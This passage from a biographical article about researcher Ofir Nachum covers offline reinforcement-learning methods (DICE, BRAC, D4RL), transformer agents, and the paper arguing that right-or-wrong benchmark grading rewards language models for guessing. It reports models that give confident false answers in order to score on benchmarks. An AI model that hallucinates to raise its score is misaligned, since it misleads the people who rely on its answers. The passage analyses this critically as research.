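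Nachum and colleagues tested DualDICE on estimating the average reward of a target policy. On Taxi, a small grid task where they could solve the equations exactly, DualDICE was about as accurate as an earlier method for estimating the same weights. DualDICE did better than the earlier method when neural networks had to learn the weights. On Cartpole, which involves balancing a pole, and Reacher, a simulated robot arm, DualDICE gave stable estimates close to the true value. The earlier method came close only on Cartpole, when the data came from a policy similar to the target, and it learned nothing useful on Reacher. The earlier method did even worse when it had to estimate the policy that produced the data.

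Another test, on a simple grid, shows how much the results depended on training. In theory, many convex functions can replace ½x² and still give the right weights, but ⅔|x|^(3/2) worked best in the test, often by a wide margin, and the team used it for Cartpole and Reacher. Their error bound has a separate term for imperfect optimisation, which they could control for linear functions but not for neural networks.

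### From evaluating policies to learning them

In December 2019, Nachum, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *AlgaeDICE*, used the same change of variables to learn a policy instead of evaluating a given one. The policy maximises its average reward minus a penalty, with weight α, for visiting states and actions in different proportions from the data. With a squared penalty, the objective becomes

(1 − γ) E[ ν(s₀, a₀) ] + (1/2α) E_D[ ( r + γ E[ν(s′, a′)] − ν(s, a) )² ]

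The policy maximises this expression while ν minimises it. An ordinary actor-critic method trains its value network on the squared term alone and does not correct for the mismatch between the data and the current policy. The starting term makes that correction. Nachum and colleagues proved that when ν is optimal, the policy update equals the one that fresh data from the current policy would give for a reward that includes the penalty.

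They first tested AlgaeDICE on a grid of four rooms with 500 short runs from a random policy, solving for ν exactly. It did almost as well with this fixed dataset as with new data, while actor-critic did worse with the fixed dataset. On simulated robots it was roughly competitive with the best methods of the time, but the agent kept collecting new experience, so the result provides little evidence about offline learning. The robot version also needed several changes that the proof doesn't cover. This version gave ν only a 5% weight in the estimate of the next state's value and took the rest from a slowly updated copy, cut off negative residuals when updating the policy, and went back to the biased single-sample square.

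Nachum and Dai (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality*, explained where such objectives come from. One can write policy evaluation as a linear program that minimizes the starting value while keeping the value of every state and action at least as high as its reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Every linear program has a dual, a second problem with the same answer. Here the dual's unknowns are the visit shares d_π, with a constraint for every state and action. Fenchel–Rockafellar duality extends this to problems with curved objectives, such as those with a squared penalty, and can turn the constrained problem into one without constraints. DualDICE, AlgaeDICE and a related method for imitating experts can all be derived this way. The tutorial assumes practically unlimited data and does not address the errors that arise with small datasets.

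In *CoinDICE*, Dai, Nachum and colleagues (2020) estimated a confidence interval for a policy's value. A hospital, for example, would want to know how bad a new policy might plausibly be. The method considers every reweighting of the recorded steps that stays close to equal weights, and the lowest and highest resulting values form the ends of the interval. The larger the dataset, the closer to equal the weights must be. The researchers proved that, with enough data, the interval contains the true value as often as intended. The method solves only two optimisation problems, while the bootstrap, a standard alternative, repeats the whole estimate on many resampled datasets.

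In 200 trials on each of three tasks (a two-action problem, Taxi and an icy grid called FrozenLake), CoinDICE's intervals were narrower than those of older methods and contained the true value about as often as they should. On Reacher, with neural networks, CoinDICE still beat the older methods, but its intervals were less reliable, which Dai and colleagues blamed on optimisation. The "true" value in that test came from a large set of networks trained on the same kind of data, so errors common to all the networks would not show up.

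### BRAC

The DICE papers were attempts to find better objectives. In *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) instead asked which parts of existing methods were necessary. The leading offline methods, BEAR and BCQ, both kept the new policy close to the one that had produced the data, but each added several other features, and it was unclear which of them mattered. Yifan Wu did the work as an intern at Google Brain.

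Their framework, behaviour regularised actor-critic (BRAC), subtracts a penalty of α times the distance between the new policy and the policy that generated the data. Trust-PCL uses a similar penalty, but measures the distance from an older policy. BRAC can apply the penalty only when it updates the policy, or also include it in the value estimates, which lowers the estimated value of actions that lead to large departures from the data's policy later.

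Wu, Tucker and Nachum used five datasets of a million steps each for each of four simulated robots. The data came from half-trained policies with varying amounts of added noise. Starting from BEAR, they changed one feature at a time and tuned the settings of every version.

| Design choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Adjust α during training, as in BEAR, or fix it | Fixed α was slightly but consistently better |
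| One, two or four value networks | One sometimes failed; four were only marginally better than two |
| Mix the networks' highest and lowest estimates, or take the lowest | The lowest was slightly better, except on the Hopper robot |
| Penalise the policy only, or the values too | Including the values was slightly better in most cases |
| Four measures of distance between policies | None was consistently best |

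The first result arises because BEAR raises α whenever the policy is too far from the data. In these runs it almost always was, so α kept growing and BEAR was in effect just applying a large penalty. The last result contradicts the argument for BEAR's choice of distance, which was meant to keep the policy within the range of recorded actions without copying their frequencies. Wu and colleagues found no benefit from this, though they expected it might matter in problems with few states.

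One of the simplest versions, with a fixed penalty in the value estimates, clearly beat BCQ. Without the penalty, the same kind of actor-critic worked on only one of the four robots. Copying the data never beat the half-trained policy that had produced the data.

Settings mattered more than most of these design choices. When Wu and colleagues reused the best settings for one distance measure with another, they wrongly concluded that the second measure was worse. Distance measures that required solving a min-max problem, like the one in DualDICE, were also more sensitive to settings. But the search for good settings involved running each policy in the simulator, which someone with only recorded data can't do. The value estimates could not replace these runs because they did not reliably predict how well a policy performed. Nachum, Dai and Tucker continued to work on this problem, and dblp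 lists three papers by them and others, from 2020 to 2022, on choosing a policy or model from recorded data.

The case for simple methods has held up well. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) still uses BRAC's two kinds of penalty as its framework. It starts from TD3+BC, a popular method whose only change to an existing online algorithm is an added term in the policy update that favors actions like those in the data.

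### D4RL

BRAC's experiments also showed a problem with the tests themselves. On data from half-trained policies, simple methods did about as well as complicated ones, so these datasets could not show which methods were better. In April 2020, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, released a harder set. Justin Fu and Aviral Kumar were at Berkeley, and Tucker and Sergey Levine were the other authors. D4RL has 42 tasks in seven families:

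- **Maze2D:** a ball must reach a fixed goal. The data come from a hand-written controller that moved between random goals.
- **AntMaze:** the four-legged ant replaces the ball and gets a reward only at the goal.
- **Gym-MuJoCo:** three simulated robots run or hop. The data come from random, half-trained and expert policies, and from mixtures of them.
- **Adroit:** a robot hand hammers a nail, opens a door, twirls a pen or moves a ball. Some datasets have only 25 human demonstrations.
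- **FrankaKitchen:** a robot arm must put several kitchen objects into the right state. In the hardest dataset, people did the parts of the task but never the whole.
- **Flow:** self-driving cars try to keep traffic moving. Some of the data come from a standard model of human driving.
- **CARLA:** a car drives through a simulated town using only camera images.

Several of these families test *stitching*. If the data contain one run from A to B and another from B to C, a good method should be able to combine them to get from A to C, which it couldn't do by copying any single recorded run.

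Each task has a dataset, usually of about a million steps, and a simulator that scores the finished policy. A score of 0 matches random actions, and 100 matches an expert or an estimate of the best possible result. To discourage tuning in the simulator, Fu and colleagues set aside some tasks for choosing settings and others for the final test.

The table gives some of their results, averaged over three runs. "Copying" means imitating the data, and BRAC is the version with the penalty in the values. CQL, or conservative Q-learning, lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data. CQL came out two months after D4RL, and Fu and colleagues added it in a later version of their paper.

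| Task | Copying | BEAR | BRAC | BCQ | AlgaeDICE | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, half-trained data | 36.1 | 41.7 | 46.3 | 40.7 | −2.2 | 44.4 |
| AntMaze, small | 65.0 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 78.9 | 0.0 | 74.0 |
| AntMaze, medium, hand-picked goals | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| AntMaze, large, random goals | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 14.9 |
| Hammering, human demonstrations | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.4 |
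| Kitchen, parts of the task only | 47.5 | 47.2 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 2.5 | 51.0 |
| Driving through the town | −1.8 | −2.7 | −2.6 | 1.9 | −11.2 | −2.6 |

On HalfCheetah, the kind of task earlier papers had used, every method except AlgaeDICE did at least slightly better than copying. On the kitchen task, only CQL did. The methods differed most clearly on the medium maze, where CQL reached the goal in most attempts and the others never did. Offline methods also beat an online one on some AntMaze and Adroit tasks, because the data already contained successes that an agent exploring on its own would rarely achieve.

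AlgaeDICE scored close to zero on most tasks, including all twelve in Gym-MuJoCo, although it had the highest score on one traffic task. The proof that its policy update is correct assumes that ν is fully optimised, which may not have happened in these runs. Fu and colleagues also mostly used default settings, which BRAC had shown can give misleading results. The scores are therefore better evidence that AlgaeDICE was hard to use than that its objective was wrong.

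### D4RL's limits and later benchmarks

Fu and colleagues acknowledged that D4RL's tasks involve little of the randomness found in medicine or financial markets, and that none has the huge choice of actions a recommendation system faces. The tasks are all simulated, because the only ways to score a policy for a real hospital or website are to deploy it or to estimate its value from old data. They considered such estimates too unreliable for a benchmark, even though DualDICE and CoinDICE were meant to provide them. Nachum and Tucker also co-wrote *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021), on testing such estimates.

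The small size of D4RL's datasets has also become a limitation. A typical one is about a thousandth the size of the largest datasets that Park, Frans and colleagues used in 2025.

Nachum and Tucker also co-wrote *RL Unplugged*, a benchmark that followed D4RL by two months. It put more weight on tasks with images and incomplete information, though its data came from the training runs of online agents. ExoRL, a later benchmark, has several tasks for each simulated robot, such as standing, walking and flipping. Researchers were also starting to train one model on recordings of many tasks, as Nachum and his co-authors did in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022).

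D4RL was still in use in 2026. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) uses it alongside ExoRL, but only for three running and hopping robots, with data from half-trained policies or mixtures that include expert data. Fu and colleagues included these robots mainly for consistency with earlier work, and built most of D4RL to go beyond them. *Minari* (2026), a public library of 338 RL datasets, includes 31 from D4RL. The rest cover areas such as Atari games, robot manipulation, following written instructions and browsing the web. The script behind each dataset is public, so anyone can regenerate or change it.

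## Large pretrained models and the move to OpenAI, 2021 to 2026

By 2021, models pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks had transformed language processing, but most RL researchers still trained a new network from scratch for every task. Nachum began working to bring pretraining to RL, mainly with Sherry Yang, a Google Brain colleague who also published as Mengjiao Yang.

### One model for many games

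In *Representation Matters* (2021), Yang and Nachum tested pretraining on standard offline RL datasets. A network first learned to turn each raw state into a more useful description, without learning a task. An ordinary algorithm then learned the task from these descriptions. This often greatly improved results, whether the algorithm copied experts, learned offline or gathered new experience.

*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022), by Kuang-Huei Lee, Nachum, Yang and others, trained one model to play 41 Atari games. The model was a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and it processed a game much as those models process text. It represented each moment of play as a series of tokens for pieces of the screen image, the score still to come, the action and the immediate reward. It was trained on recordings of other agents that were still learning to play, and learned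 to predict the score still to come, the action and the reward.

Those recordings contain a lot of bad play, which plain imitation would reproduce. The model therefore predicts its future score before it picks an action, and the program shifts that prediction towards higher scores by multiplying the probability of each score R by exp(κR). If the model initially predicts a 90% chance of scoring 1 and a 10% chance of scoring 3, setting κ to 1.5 raises the chance of 3 to 69%, and the model will usually pick an action typical of runs that scored 3.

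The largest version, with 200 million parameters, reached about 126% of human performance, averaged over the middle half of the games. The recordings it was trained on averaged 101% on the same measure. Larger versions did better than smaller ones, and fine-tuning adapted the model quickly to games it had not trained on.

A model that imitates high scorers can make bad choices when scores depend on luck. If a few recorded players got rich from lottery tickets, the model will buy lottery tickets. In *Dichotomy of Control* (2022), Yang, Dale Schuurmans, Pieter Abbeel and Nachum replaced the score with a learned summary of the future and trained that summary to leave out anything due to chance.

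Yang, Nachum and four others surveyed the field in *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023). "Foundation model" is another name for a large pretrained model. They covered models that generate behaviour or predict its results, models that describe states, and language models that act as agents. One obstacle they discussed is that internet text and video rarely include the actions and rewards RL needs. Nachum and Yang also helped organise a NeurIPS workshop of the same name in December 2022. Nachum was one of many co-authors on RT-1 and Q-Transformer, two Google papers on controlling robots with transformers.

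### The move to OpenAI

Nachum left Google for OpenAI between late 2022 and September 2024, most likely in 2023. He wrote his 2022 papers at Google. A page for the workshop's second edition, in December 2023, lists OpenAI among the organisers' affiliations but does not match affiliations to names. There is no documented public explanation from him for the move.

The first firm evidence of his work at OpenAI is his credit on o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in preview in September 2024. OpenAI's contributions page for o1 lists him under "Reasoning Research" in the "Contributors" group, below "Foundational Contributors" and "Core Contributors". The page does not describe what anyone in that group did. He is not on any of its safety lists. Łukasz Kaiser, who had written about memory with him during the residency, is listed under "Leadership".

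His position in late 2026 is not documented. The Org lists his title at OpenAI as "Researcher". The latest dated evidence is from spring 2026, when *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, a Georgia Tech notice about a forthcoming *Nature* article, described him as one of three co-authors from OpenAI.

### From writing to judging

That article grew out of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 paper by Kalai, Nachum, Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI. The paper is about hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models give as fact. As an example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

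In pretraining, a model learns to imitate the distribution of a huge body of text. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into a useful assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces hallucinations even if the training text contains no errors, and that the way developers test models keeps post-training from removing them.

For pretraining, they compare writing text with an easier job, which is to look at a statement and judge whether it is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones, with |V| and |E| members. The judge's test consists half of valid statements from the training distribution and half of errors picked at random from E. Any base model can act as the judge: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. The share of the model's own output that is false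 then satisfies

error rate ≥ 2 × (judging error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model's own output scores above the 1/|E| threshold and how often the training text does.

The proof starts from the fact that the test is half valid and half false, so twice the judging error rate equals the share of valid text that the judge rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts. Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so if the judge accepts a tenth of all errors, the model writes those errors at least a tenth of the time. If the judge rejects 30% of the valid text, a calibrated model also produces statements below the 1/|E| threshold 30% of the time. Few of these can be valid, because there are at most |V| valid statements and each has a probability of no more than 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors.

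A birthday shows how tight the bound can be. One date is right and 364 are wrong. A model that knows nothing gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong on half the test. Because the model puts no date above the threshold, the share of such dates is zero in both its output and the training text, and δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often the model gets the date wrong.

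The argument depends on δ being small. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large because the training text usually gives a date. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If the statements above the threshold made up 80% of the model's output but only 70% of the training text, scaling down their probabilities would improve the training score, so a well-trained model should not have such a gap. This fits OpenAI's earlier measurements on multiple-choice questions, which found that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after RL.

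The result therefore applies only to calibrated base models. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise abstained, would never hallucinate.

### Facts seen once

Birthdays are hard because no pattern links them to anything else. Kalai and Vempala had already proved a bound for such arbitrary facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). The 2025 paper derives a version of that bound from the judging argument and extends it to include questions and abstentions.

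The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 of 1,000 recorded bird sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in a training text are about people whose birthday appears only once, about 20% of further statements would be about people whose birthday never appeared. A calibrated model still gives dates for those people about as often as the text would, and nearly all of those dates are wrong.

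The theorem makes strong assumptions. Each question has a single right answer, drawn at random from a list of possible ones and independently of all other answers. There is only one way to write each answer, and the training text contains only that answer or "I don't know". Then, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples.

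Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. That is a large-sample approximation. With s at 20%, m at 364 and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for a million. They also proved that some calibrated algorithm has an error rate barely above s, so the bound can't be raised much.

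Real facts are rarely this arbitrary. A surname is a clue to someone's nationality, and a field of study is a clue to the title of a dissertation. The theorem describes birthdays well, but it describes most other knowledge less accurately.

Kalai and colleagues attribute other hallucinations to poor models rather than rare facts. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, for example, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word and reliably found one. V3 had the information but could not use it well. The paper's main inequality applies here too, because a model that is bad at judging such answers must also be bad at giving them.

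### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.01, while abstaining scores zero. They examined ten popular benchmarks, including the science test GPQA and the coding test SWE-bench. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though its scale might still rank an abstention below a fair answer containing a hallucination.

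Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions. A right answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. With a confidence of p, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is above t. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) A guess held with 60% confidence then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. Under ordinary grading the same guess scores +0.6. At 80% confidence, answering is worthwhile under both rules.

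Several Indian entrance exams penalize wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that other researchers had already built hallucination tests with penalties. They go further by calling for the instructions to state the penalty and for the main benchmarks to adopt it. When the penalty is stated, a single model can adjust its answers and do best whatever the penalty is. Otherwise, a model that often declines to answer can score higher or lower than one that usually guesses, depending on the penalty the examiner chose.

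*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's post announcing the paper, illustrated the problem with two of the company's models from that year, tested on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column here subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
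| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than the other model, although it was wrong almost three times as often. A penalty of only a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking. Accuracy can therefore hide hallucinations, but this comparison doesn't establish that accuracy-based grading caused them, because the two models differ in much more than their willingness to guess.

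### Objections and later evidence

That causal claim is the weakest part of the paper. Developers can reward abstention in training whatever the public leaderboards measure. OpenAI evidently got gpt-5-thinking-mini to abstain on half of SimpleQA while accuracy was still the usual measure. OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but argues that they set the wrong incentives, because a developer who trains for honesty loses places on the leaderboard. This is plausible, but the 2025 paper did not test it. Vempala called it "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the work.

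Another objection is to the definition of a hallucination. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's original framework, a statement counts as a fact simply because the document distribution can produce it. A model trained on Wikipedia would then hallucinate whenever it made a statement not in Wikipedia, even a true one. This objection applies less to the 2025 version, whose set of valid statements can include truths missing from the training text. That version still assumes that the training text has no errors. Kalai and colleagues reply that errors in real text should only make a model's output worse.

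Search only partly solves the problem. A model can look up a birthday, but when a search fails, right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess. Search also does little to help a model count letters.

The complaint that three categories are too few is harder to answer. A wrong birthday and a wrong drug dose each count as one error, as does a biography, whether it has one false sentence or twenty. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and say that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm done in each use but would be impractical to set. People may also dislike an assistant that declines half their questions. Stated thresholds partly address this, since someone who wants a best guess can set the threshold at zero. But thresholds work only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and the scoring rule rewards that match without providing a way to achieve it.

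The later version appeared in *Nature* on 22 April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a title that puts the grading argument first. It added experiments that gave four leading models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with different instructions about when to abstain, according to *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, the notes to the published code. These experiments can show whether models respond to the instructions, but not whether models would hallucinate less if developers had trained them with different leaderboards in mind.

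At least one prominent evaluation in 2026, Artificial Analysis's knowledge test AA-Omniscience, has a main index that subtracts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions. The blog Live in the Future reported in the spring that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had set the test's accuracy record, at 57%. On the questions it failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten instead of abstaining, so it was wrong on a little under 39% of all questions. The blog calls this outcome "structurally inevitable", which is a stronger claim than the theory supports, because the lower bound does not apply to a post-trained model that has lost its calibration. AA-Omniscience is a separate test, whereas Kalai and colleagues had wanted to change the benchmarks that developers already used. It is unclear whether any of the ten they examined has adopted a penalty.

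Nachum does not appear to have commented publicly, in his own name, on AI safety or the risks of advanced AI. The hallucination paper is a jointly written argument about reliability, and OpenAI's post lists him among nine "announcement contributors" without attributing any statement to him.
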